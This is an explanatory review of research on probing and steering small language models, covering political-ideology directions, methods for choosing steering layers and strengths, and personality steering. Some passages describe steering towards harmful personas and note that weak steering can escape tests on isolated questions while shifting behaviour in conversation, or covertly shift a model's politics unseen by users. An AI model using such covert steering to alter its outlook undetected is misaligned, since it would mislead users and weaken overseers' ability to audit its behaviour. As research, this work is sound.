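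Tam named the features by reading their top tweets, and the names are imprecise. *The Amplifying Mirror* says feature 19268 is about voting rights and democracy, but *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), which uses the same features, calls it progressive legislative advocacy. Feature 12677 supposedly represents social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns, but it was also active for prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car in the base model (Llama 3.1 8B before its developer trained it to be an assistant).

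*The Neutral Mask* also shows that a probe can give a misleading reading of a model's politics. Tam gave the assistant version 84 unfinished sentences, on topics from abortion to cooking steak, and it continued them in a balanced way. Yet nearly all of the prompts scored on the Republican side of the probe. Their average score was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for tweets by Republicans. None of the five policy features was active for any of the prompts. A constant component made up 68% of the average score, and much of the rest came from a feature for formal, itemised writing, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

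Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets, but this is hard to reconcile with the two parties' scores, −0.086 and 0.080, which average close to zero. Whatever the cause, a probe's zero point and units may mean little for text unlike its training data. A change in score between two similar prompts is probably safer to interpret than the score itself.

### One axis or several

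Left and right are bundles of positions, and people do not always hold the whole bundle. France's National Front combined nationalism with fairly left-wing economic policies, and a libertarian may want both low taxes and legal drugs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for four directions instead of one:

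| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers took 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 statements on them from the political left and right. They then ran the statements through eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To find the directions, they used linear probes, differences of means, and the principal component of the differences between paired left and right statements. Probes were the most reliable, identifying the side of new statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. The principal-component method was near chance in several models.

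Their most striking example of confusion between the dimensions comes from layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, where the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing idea. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. By layer 28 it had fallen to −0.17. Hu and colleagues say that the model mixes up these concepts in early layers and separates them later. However, the model's activations for left and right statements barely differ in early layers, so the principal-component method used to find these directions may have found a pattern of wording that the pairs had in common. In that case, the similarity would be weak evidence that the model mixes up the political concepts.

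A more useful comparison is with an ordinary left–right probe, trained on all four dimensions together. It did well on statements like those in its training data, but its accuracy dropped on new material from a political questionnaire and a media-bias test, while that of the four specialised probes held up. This supports using several axes rather than one, at least for classifying unfamiliar statements.

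But Hu and colleagues report that each specialised probe was also highly accurate on the new statements from all four dimensions. If a probe trained only on equality and markets can sort statements about religion or guns into left and right, the dimensions must have something in common. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) provides behavioural evidence for this. Prompts that pushed models in a political direction moved them on the economic and social axes together, although the study does not identify the mechanism.

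A model can have both a general political axis and several specific ones. Suppose four directions, one for each topic, each have a cosine similarity of just 0.3 with the others. Their average still has a similarity of about 0.69 with each of them, so a single probe along it would do reasonably but not very well on every topic. The same overlap would make steering imprecise. Using a general left–right direction to push a model to the right on taxes would probably also affect its answers about religion.

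A single left-right axis may fit American politics better than politics elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that Americans' party loyalties and their views on separate issues have become increasingly aligned. Models trained on American text will learn that attitudes to guns, taxes and abortion are correlated, and a probe trained on data about Congress will reflect that correlation. In other countries, political scientists often need a second axis. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on an economic scale and a cultural one, which runs from green and libertarian positions to traditional and nationalist ones. In the European Parliament, the second dimension is support for or opposition to European integration.

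### Outside the United States and in larger models

Kim and colleagues tested their American probes on 411 political parties from around the world, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which rates parties' platforms. The overall correlation in Llama 2 was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for American lawmakers. It was far higher in New Zealand (0.92), Australia (0.92), Canada (0.88) and the United Kingdom (0.85), and weak or negative in some other countries. Each country has few parties, so the national figures are rough. Still, those four countries are all mainly English-speaking, and the direction ranks parties backwards in some others, so it is not a universal left–right axis.

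A failure of the American direction would not prove that a model has no direction for European politics. Nourji trained new probes for 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, with scores calculated from votes by the same method as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached these correlations:

| Model | US Congress, 2019–2021 | European Parliament, 1999–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.85 | 0.42 |
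| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.46 |

Probes for the three Congresses that sat between 1999 and 2005 scored 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the gap. Nourji suggests that models have read less about most European members, much of it in languages other than English, and that the European left–right dimension may fit poorly with the American one. The European task is also harder in itself. A probe can rank members of Congress fairly well by detecting which of two parties they belong to, but the European Parliament had members from fifteen countries in several political groups.

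The same attention heads tended to predict ideology best in both settings. When Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they did this, the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Rankings from the letter-reversing task matched them less well, at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji sees this as evidence of a partly shared structure for politics. It could also result from the prompts, which were almost identical for the two parliaments and quite different for the letter-reversing task. Some heads may simply carry information about a named person to the end of a sentence like "In 1999, she said that". Using the same prompt to predict something unpolitical, such as the person's age, would help distinguish these explanations. Even if the heads are the same, the directions within them may differ, which comparing rankings does not test.

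*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave political tests to eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that the language shifted their measured positions, especially on economics. The study looked at answers rather than activations, but its result is a reason not to assume that a probe trained on English prompts will work on a conversation in Polish.

All of these probing results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the ones most people use. Even within this range, Hu and colleagues found that left and right economic statements were more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 3-billion one. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) use the term "ideological depth" for how complex and robust a model's political representations are, which can vary between models. Tam points out that larger models might spread partisanship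 over more layers or represent it in a different shape. Small models have political directions so consistently that it would be surprising if larger ones had none, but only people with access to a large model's activations can check.

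## How changing activations changes what a model says

To steer a model, a researcher derives a direction from examples, picks the layers and tokens at which to move the activations along it, and decides how far to move them (the strength). The researcher then compares the resulting text with what the model writes without steering. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the layer and the strength, since a bad choice of either can leave the text unchanged or turn it into nonsense.

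### Deriving a steering vector

Most methods start with two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as statements by extraverts and statements by introverts. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

If the extraverted statements average (3, 4, 1) and the introverted ones average (0, 0, 1), then v is (3, 4, 0). Researchers often divide v by its length, here 5, to get (0.6, 0.8, 0). This vector has length 1, so the strength alone sets the size of the change.

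*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) traces the method's history. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which used the difference between a single pair of contrasting prompts. Any one pair will also differ in ways unrelated to the intended property. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many pairs, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the writing of the examples.

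Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If all the extraverted statements are also more cheerful, the vector will include cheerfulness. The vector also depends on the comparison set. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrasted a trait with its opposite in some experiments, and with whatever the model wrote from an empty prompt in others. The empty prompt is convenient for traits without a clear opposite, but the vector may then include other differences between the two sets, such as topic or format.

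Kim and colleagues steered with probe weights instead. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) traces this approach to a 2023 method called inference-time intervention. It can fail in cases like the earlier example, where Republican tweets centred on (1, 1) and Democratic ones on (−1, −1), with a very noisy first number. The probe's direction there is about (0.01, 1). Moving the average Democratic tweet two units in that direction gives about (−0.98, 1), which the probe scores as typically Republican although the first number has hardly changed. If the model's later layers rely on the first number, its output will hardly change either. Adding the difference of means, (2, 2), changes both numbers and moves the average Democratic tweet to the Republican average.

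A sparse autoencoder is another source of vectors. The researcher searches its features for one that responds to the property, then raises that feature's value or holds it at a high level. Anthropic demonstrated this on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024. The method needs no contrasting examples, but someone has to train the autoencoder and work out what its features represent. Evidence on how well these features steer is mixed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperformed them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in response that sparse autoencoders can outperform other methods.

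### Changing the activations

The basic operation is to add a multiple of the vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv.

Because activations usually grow from layer to layer, a push of 5 units might overwhelm an early one and barely affect a late one. One remedy is to scale the push to the activation's length, written ‖h‖:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v, with v of length 1.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

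h′ = h − (h · v)v, again with v of length 1.

Suppose the activation h is (2, 1, 0) and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Ablation subtracts 2.0 × v, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component along v. Addition at 20% of h's length instead adds 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45 units, along v and gives about (2.27, 1.36, 0).

Suppose the change comes after the last layer, where the model scores each candidate word by multiplying the activation with that word's stored list. The list for "party" minus the list for "book" is (1, 2, 0). Before steering, "party" leads "book" by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 points, so its odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Addition raises the lead to about 4.98, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Ablation changes the lead to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which makes "book" more likely than "party".

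Ablation had a much larger effect here, although it may sound milder. It sets the component along v to zero, which may not be a normal value. If ordinary text in this model averaged 2.0 along v, ablation would push the model strongly towards introversion.

Published descriptions of strength can be hard to compare. Kim and colleagues changed the outputs of up to 96 attention heads instead of the residual stream, and multiplied α by the standard deviation of each head's activations. Tam used strengths of 0.15 to 0.3, but described them in one place as fractions of the activation's length and in another as proportional to its component along the direction. In the example above, the length (2.24) and the component (2.0) are nearly the same. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the length, so the two rules could differ greatly. If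 the component were negative, the second rule would also steer in the opposite direction.

A researcher must also decide which tokens to steer. Kim and colleagues changed the activations for every token the model generated, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly changed those for every token of the prompt. Steering only the last token is another option. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so changing the activations for the prompt's tokens can affect the answer long after the model has started writing.

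### Choosing a layer

The layer where a probe reads a property best is often not the best layer to steer. Cintas and colleagues found the clearest separation between personas in the last third of a model, and Kim and colleagues found the most predictive heads mainly in the middle. When Kim and colleagues steered Llama 2, the correlation between steering strength and the political slant of its essays was 0.54 for layers 1 to 21 and −0.02 for layers 22 to 32. Yet a probe on one head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' ideology scores almost as well as the best probe anywhere in the model. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of steering the late layers, which probably contained fewer of the heads that the researchers changed. It is still good evidence that a model can carry information in places where changing it has very little effect.

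This is probably because a change needs later layers to act on it. Pushing activations in a politically conservative direction in the middle of a model can affect which facts and arguments the model retrieves, and therefore the words it produces. After the last layer, the same push can only favour words whose stored lists of numbers point along the vector. Tam rejected the deepest layer for this reason, although the probe was most accurate there. Layer 14 seemed too early because the partisan representation had only begun to stabilise, so Tam chose layer 18 of 32 as a compromise.

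*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layers for reading and for steering in three models that handle several types of input. The best layer for reading was anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, while the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74%. It also tested a way to predict the best steering layer from how much information a layer contained and how many layers came after it. The method failed for one model, MiniCPM, in which the information was available by layer 10 but steering worked best at layer 19. Perhaps the later parts of that model only use the information once it reaches a certain form.

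Probes can also work almost equally well at many layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes on one dataset stayed close to their maximum AUC from three eighths of the way through the model to the end, within 0.01 in a Llama and a Qwen model and within 0.03 in a Gemma model. When scores are this close, small quirks in the data can determine which layer scores highest.

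Some reading scores are still useful for making a shortlist of layers to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by d′, which measures how far apart two groups of activations are relative to their spread. Across three models, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of the 110 in a full search. d′ may work well partly because it has no upper limit, so it can distinguish between layers where a probe's accuracy is already near its maximum. But the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to essays. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which studied speech models, found almost no correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there in one setting (0.004), but a clear one in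 another (0.64), so the shortlisted layers still have to be steered to find out which one works.

The best layer to steer can differ even within one model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested every second layer of three models. For personas such as psychopathy, steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Tam chose layer 18 for partisanship in the same model. The best layer for personas was 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

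Steering a single layer sometimes has no lasting effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer along a probe's weights changed the activations there, but the change faded within a few layers and the output stayed the same. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the end. They suspect that later layers compensate for the disturbance. Another possibility is that later layers don't use a vector made from probe weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a block of five neighbouring layers because the causal effect is spread across them, and chooses the block by that effect instead of by probe accuracy. Steering several layers makes the strength harder to judge because the changes add up in the residual stream.

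### Choosing a strength

Steering has no noticeable effect if the push is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong. Kim and colleagues found that when α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of the essays from each of their three models were coherent. At an α of −50, Mistral's essay on abortion kept repeating a phrase about people who "are not able to work".

Suppose a model is completing "I feel" and has only three candidate words, "fine" (with a score of 4), "glad" (2) and "ecstatic" (0). Each unit of steering towards joy adds 1 point to the score of "glad" and 2 points to the score of "ecstatic", but doesn't change the score of "fine".

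| Strength | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| 8 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the probability of most words rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. When a model is steered towards joy, for example, "glad" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as "ecstatic" replaces it. Words related to the target concept peak at higher strengths than unrelated words. This creates a useful range of strengths in which the concept is more likely but the model can still choose from a variety of words. Above that range, a few words dominate. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in real models. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for sycophancy included "brilliant"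 and "superior".

Very strong steering also leaves the prompt with almost no effect on the output. Before each layer processes an activation, the model rescales it to a standard size. Two prompts might have activations (2, 1, 0) and (−1, 3, 0), which point in very different directions. Adding the steering vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 100 gives (62, 81, 0) and (59, 83, 0). After rescaling to length 1, these are about (0.61, 0.79, 0) and (0.58, 0.82, 0), which are nearly identical. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows without limit, the model's output comes to depend only on the steering vector. The most likely token may then be unrelated to the concept, such as a dash or a full stop, which the model repeats.

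Their theory also covers weak steering. They measure a model's general performance by its error in predicting ordinary text, and show that when α is near zero this error grows with α², so doubling a weak push quadruples the added error. This follows because they assume a perfectly trained model, whose error is already as low as possible, so moving it in any direction makes it worse. Tests on a million tokens of web text produced the expected U-shaped curve in real models. The researchers conclude that steering necessarily harms performance, but this depends on what one counts as harm. A model steered towards joy should become worse at predicting ordinary web pages even if its own joyful writing is fluent. The result does suggest that weak steering does little damage, which helps anyone who wants to change a model's outlook without making its text noticeably worse.

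Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing α by finding the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the value at which the output best expresses the concept without exceeding a set loss of quality. The right value still varies between prompts. A model that is already writing cheerfully needs less steering toward cheerfulness than one writing an obituary, so a fixed α may be too strong for the first and too weak for the second.

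Researchers have therefore tried varying the strength. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) attribute incoherence to activations outside the model's normal range. They estimate the usual activations for the target behavior from examples, then push each token's activations as far as possible without leaving the region that contains 95% of those in the examples. Averaged over seven tests, this steered better than CAA in all six of their models, though only slightly in two.

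Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train a method that adjusts the steering strength, α, to the context. At each layer they learn a second vector c and compute α from the activation h, roughly as c · h plus a constant. The steering direction stays fixed, but α can change from one token to the next and even switch sign, which reverses the effect. In one demonstration, a single steering vector made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative. The method outperformed a fixed strength in nearly every combination of task and model. Another adaptive method in the same tests did no better than a fixed strength, so varying α is not enough to improve steering.

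### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering and prompting both act on the probability a model gives to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. On this account, examples in the prompt are evidence for the persona, and steering changes the prior. If N is the number of examples, the relationship is

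log odds of the persona = b + aα + γNᵏ.

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, a and γ set how much each influence counts, and k is less than 1 because each extra example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, so the model answers in character about 2% of the time. A push that adds 2 to the log odds raises this to 12%. Enough examples to add 4 would alone raise it to 50%. With both, the log odds are 2 and the probability is 88%. The push therefore adds 10 percentage points without the examples and 38 with them. Someone who tests a weak steering vector only on isolated questions could conclude that it is nearly harmless and miss a much larger effect in conversations that already encourage the same behavior.

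To test the formula, the researchers used five personas from the Anthropic collection that Cintas and colleagues drew on, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions answered in character, then asked whether it would make a new statement, while steering at various strengths. They fitted the four constants for each persona using some of the strengths and predicted the results at the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and were equally accurate for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take before the model was more likely than not to answer in character.

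This is strong evidence that the two influences add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that anything like belief is involved. In the "party" and "book" example, a push added a fixed amount to the log odds simply because of how a model turns activations into word probabilities. The experiments averaged results over many prompts and used mostly yes-or-no answers, and it is unclear how the formula would apply to an essay. The formula also works only over a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond that range, answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained, as one would expect if a very strong push overwhelms the prompt's influence. In one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

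### Steering compared with prompting and retraining

Prompting usually controls a model better than steering does. When Wu and colleagues compared methods on two Gemma 2 models in early 2025, prompting came first and retraining second. Most later comparisons have produced similar results for prompting. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) summarizes several of them, concluding that prompting remains a strong baseline and can offer a better balance between control and text quality.

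The gap between prompting and steering depends on what the researcher wants to change. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting worked better overall, but steering matched or beat it for the broadest behaviors and fell further behind as the target became more specific. The strongest steering method did best on personality, slightly ahead of sentiment and features of language. This pattern makes sense if a single direction captures a broad tendency, such as being more agreeable, but not the details of when and how to show it. Imposing a general outlook on a model may therefore be one of the easier uses of steering.

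Prompts also act more selectively than steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated the effect of a prompt as a kind of steering and measured how much it changed the activations for each token. The prompt changed them strongly for some tokens and hardly at all for others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally on every token. An instruction to sound conservative might matter a lot when the model chooses between "undocumented" and "illegal", and very little when it writes "the". The researchers then trained a small model to imitate this pattern by setting a separate steering strength for each token. This method outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting, including on personas. Much of steering's disadvantage may therefore come from using a fixed strength, which researchers can improve.

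Steering compares better with retraining when examples are scarce. Hsu and colleagues gave their adaptive steering method and two light forms of retraining ten sample answers for each of 11 tasks, and steering did as well or better. But steering also had up to 200 labelled prompts to derive its direction from, which are easier to collect than sample answers but still gave it extra information.

Steering takes less computation to run than a prompt but more work to set up. Adding a vector at one layer takes about 4,000 additions per token, in a model that does billions of calculations for each token. A prompt takes somewhat more computation because the model has to process its tokens. But a person can write a prompt in a few minutes, while steering requires labelled examples, access to the activations and a search for a good layer and strength. During that search, the model writes many steered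 answers, and people or another model grade them. Mapping a concept thoroughly takes far more computation. Tam's final set of probes and autoencoders took over 50 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and developing the procedure took over 1,000. A developer who only wants to shift a model's tone could skip most of this work.

Steering offers finer control over degree than a prompt does. An operator can raise the steering strength α from 0.15 to 0.16, whereas the difference between "somewhat conservative" and "fairly conservative" is unclear. But the same α can have different effects on different prompts, so setting it precisely doesn't guarantee exact control over the output.

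A model's operators can read its prompt, but they can't tell what a steering vector does by looking at its thousands of numbers. If the vector comes from a probe, though, they can also use it to measure how strongly a concept is present in any text. Hsu and colleagues found that the directions learned in retraining were little better than random ones at measuring this, even when they changed the model's behavior effectively. Steering can therefore be more transparent to operators than retraining, although users can't see it.

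## Steering personality and moral values

A company may want a patient tutor, a blunt editor or an adviser that shares its user's priorities. On current tests, steering gives a model a broad personality trait about as well as a carefully written prompt or light retraining does. The evidence is much weaker that personality traits are independent of each other and of reasoning ability, and that steering can fit a model to one person's values.

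### Adding and combining traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made a steering vector for each end of the Big Five traits, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. For each vector, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and 40 questions likely to bring it out. The target model answered half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference of means between the two sets of answers became the vector. The researchers then steered a single layer with it and tested the result on the other 20 questions. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100:

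| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model was already so dependable that it had little room to improve. Self-interest rose only slightly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. That may not fully explain the result, because developers presumably train against carelessness too, yet the carelessness vector raised the carelessness score from 3 to 96.

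To test combinations of vectors, the researchers rewrote a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as everyday situations and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the steered model's responses. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

They also report that scores rise in proportion to α, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But scores can correlate highly with α without being proportional to it. In the table, the ratings for nervousness rise by 6, 33 and then 51 points, yet their correlation with α is 0.95. An operator can expect a higher α to produce more of a trait, but not necessarily twice as much when α doubles.

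### Varying the trait with the situation

A fixed vector pushes equally hard in every situation, whereas an outgoing person is usually quieter at a funeral than at a party. Feng and colleagues added a step in which the model reads the conversation before each reply and chooses a strength between −2 and 2 for each trait. The system ignores strengths of 0.5 or less in either direction and adds up the remaining vectors. In one test, the model plays a food-truck owner who has a long queue and no time to prepare for the next day, and who is invited to join a local association. The unsteered model politely weighs the offer, while the steered one begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator.

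Steered replies won 73% to 91% of comparisons with unsteered ones, depending on the model. This test favours the steered model because only its replies draw on an extra analysis of how the character should feel. Giving the unsteered model the same analysis as text would show how much the steering itself contributes.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, adapt steering to the situation by changing the activity of individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward network. They sorted questions into 30 topics, such as family and parenting. For each topic, they prompted the model to answer with a trait and then with its opposite, and recorded which neurons were active at least 10 percentage points more often in one case than the other. Their method, IRIS, measures how closely the model's activity on a new question resembles the pattern for each topic. It boosts the trait's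 neurons in proportion to that resemblance and switches off some of the neurons for the opposite trait.

The topic still affected the result. Answers about history and nostalgia, for example, were less neurotic than answers on other topics. Unexpectedly, steering towards low openness sometimes made the model refuse to engage with the user at all, which may be consistent with closed-mindedness but makes the model a poor assistant.

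### Comparison with prompting and retraining

Both studies used PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions per trait. A model rates the answers from 1 to 5 for each end of the trait, and the score is the sum of the two ratings. The maximum is therefore 10. A method with no effect would score about 6, since a model that is naturally extraverted would do well at one end and equally badly at the other. Wei and colleagues also built a harder test, SPBench, that covers all 30 topics. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B:

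| Method | PersonalityBench | SPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 8.70 |
| Prompt with a model-written description of the trait | 9.43 | 9.10 |
| NPTI, an earlier method that changes neurons | 9.43 | 9.09 |
| IRIS | 9.59 | 9.26 |
| PERSONA | 9.60 | not tested |
| Light retraining | 9.61 | 9.27 |

A good prompt works nearly as well as the best steering methods. Nearly all of PERSONA's lead over the longer prompt comes from openness and neuroticism, and on the other three traits their scores are within 0.02 points of each other. The one-adjective prompt had almost no effect on openness, where it scored only 6.31.

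The smallest differences in the table probably mean little. Wei and colleagues warn that PersonalityBench scores are near their maximum. The two studies give identical PersonalityBench results for the prompts, NPTI and retraining, down to the variances, so at least one team probably copied these from an earlier paper. If the rating model had changed in the meantime, that alone could shift scores by a tenth of a point. When five people ranked answers from four methods, they put IRIS first 35% of the time and the longer prompt first 29%, where chance would be 25%. IRIS's advantage over the prompt is modest, but it fits the earlier finding that steering compares best with prompting when the target is a broad trait.

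### Choosing layers and attention heads

PERSONA steers at one layer, while Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered at two in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. To choose a default layer for each trait, they gave the model neutral prompts, applied a very small push at each layer, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed and how often the most likely word changed. They used the most responsive layer as the default. For each new prompt, they also found the layer that responded most, then steered at both layers, with 80% of the weight on the default and 20% on the other.

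In Llama 3 8B, this produced an average gap of 2.6 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, between steering towards the high and low ends of a trait. The gap was 3.2 for agreeableness but only 1.2 for openness. Using both layers worked better than using either alone. The researchers compare their result with 2.6 for prompting and 2.7 to 2.9 for two kinds of retraining, but those figures come from another study with a different scoring method. Their way of choosing layers is also weak because it finds where steering changes the output most, whether or not the change relates to personality.

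*Steering at the Source* limits steering to three attention heads. The researchers hypothesized that steering the whole residual stream makes the text incoherent because it also amplifies unrelated information. To find the heads, they computed a persona vector for each one and measured how much it contributed to the persona vector of its whole attention layer. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B and three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B stood out for all six personas tested. When the researchers set the outputs of the three Qwen heads to zero, prompts to adopt a persona had much less effect, but the text stayed coherent.

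They then compared five places to steer, using the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For humour in Qwen, it reached 60.7, against 17.8 for the residual stream after the feed-forward network. The exceptions in Llama all involved pushing the model towards harmful traits. The personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", so it is unclear how well the method would work for the Big Five traits. In two larger models, heads of this kind were spread over several layers, which would make them harder to target.

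### Are personality traits independent?

Traits are simplest to combine if their directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that the outgoing vector is (1, 0) and the compassionate one is (0.3, 0.95), each with a length of about 1. Their sum is (1.3, 0.95), which pushes the model 30% further towards outgoing than the outgoing vector alone. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one gives (0.7, −0.95), which pushes the model 30% less far. An operator who changes one trait therefore has to readjust the other.

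Feng and colleagues call their vectors approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but their measurements include exceptions. The nervous and careless vectors, for example, point in partly similar directions, perhaps because anxious people in stories also tend to be distracted. They report that the side effects of such overlap are predictable, so an operator could correct for them.

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that personality traits are orthogonal and occupy a different part of activation space from reasoning. However, the training procedure penalised overlap between the five trait directions, so the low overlap it found is almost no evidence of how the model represents personality without that penalty. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the study reports no reasoning test results.

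Bhandari and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the directions for the five traits are not independent. They applied principal component analysis to the directions and found that three components explained 93% to 96% of the variation in four models. If the five directions were at right angles and equal in length, three components would explain at most 75%. Differences in length could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

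Some overlap between traits may be accurate, since the Big Five are correlated in people too, as Harada and Hamada point out. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and extraverts tend to be open to new experiences. A steering vector that captured extraversion as it occurs in people might therefore raise openness a little. That would help someone writing a believable character, but it would be a nuisance for anyone who wants to control the five traits separately.

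The evidence that personality is separate from reasoning is also limited. When Feng and colleagues ran their adaptive system on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. But the system had set the steering strength near zero for these questions, so it was hardly steering the model. *Steering at the Source* found that MMLU scores usually stayed within 0.5% of normal even when steering had made the model's writing incoherent, so choosing one of four letters evidently requires much less than writing a coherent answer.

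Bhandari and colleagues kept the steering strength constant. On MMLU, Llama 3's accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, it fell by 6 points when they steered towards high extraversion or low openness, and rose by 2 with high neuroticism. They report using 500 ARC questions, but all eleven accuracies are even whole numbers, which is very unlikely with 500 questions but would always happen with 50. If there were 50, a drop of 6 points is three questions. These results rule out a collapse in reasoning at moderate strengths, but they can't establish that personality and reasoning are separate.

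It is also unclear how far a trait measured in one way will show up in another. Harada and Hamada boosted the feed-forward units most selective for one trait and suppressed those for another. For some traits, a linear probe then detected the target trait in more than 80% of cases. When the model had to name the trait that a questionnaire item described, the same kind of intervention made it name the target trait in about half of cases at best. It often named a third trait instead, usually extraversion. A change in a probe's reading can thus greatly overstate the change in output. But the output was a single word naming a trait, so the experiment does not test whether a questionnaire score predicts how a steered model behaves.

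Bhandari and colleagues addressed that question more directly by using both a questionnaire and everyday social situations. In Llama 3, the gap between high and low steering averaged 2.6 points on the questionnaire and about 2.1 in the situations. In Ministral 8B, the average gap was smaller on the questionnaire, at about 2.3 points, than in the situations, at 2.7 to 3.2. Questionnaire scores seem to be a rough guide to how a model will answer in conversation. None of these studies tested whether a model steered to be conscientious would check its work more carefully during a long task.

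### Keeping a model close to its default character

Steering can also keep a model's character from changing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each role. The roles varied most along a similar dimension in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end, close to the default Assistant, and fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average across the roles.

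When the analysis was repeated with 240 traits, the main axis ran from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to ones like flippant, mercurial and bitter. This could help explain why the Big Five directions overlap, since high conscientiousness and low neuroticism both resemble the default Assistant.

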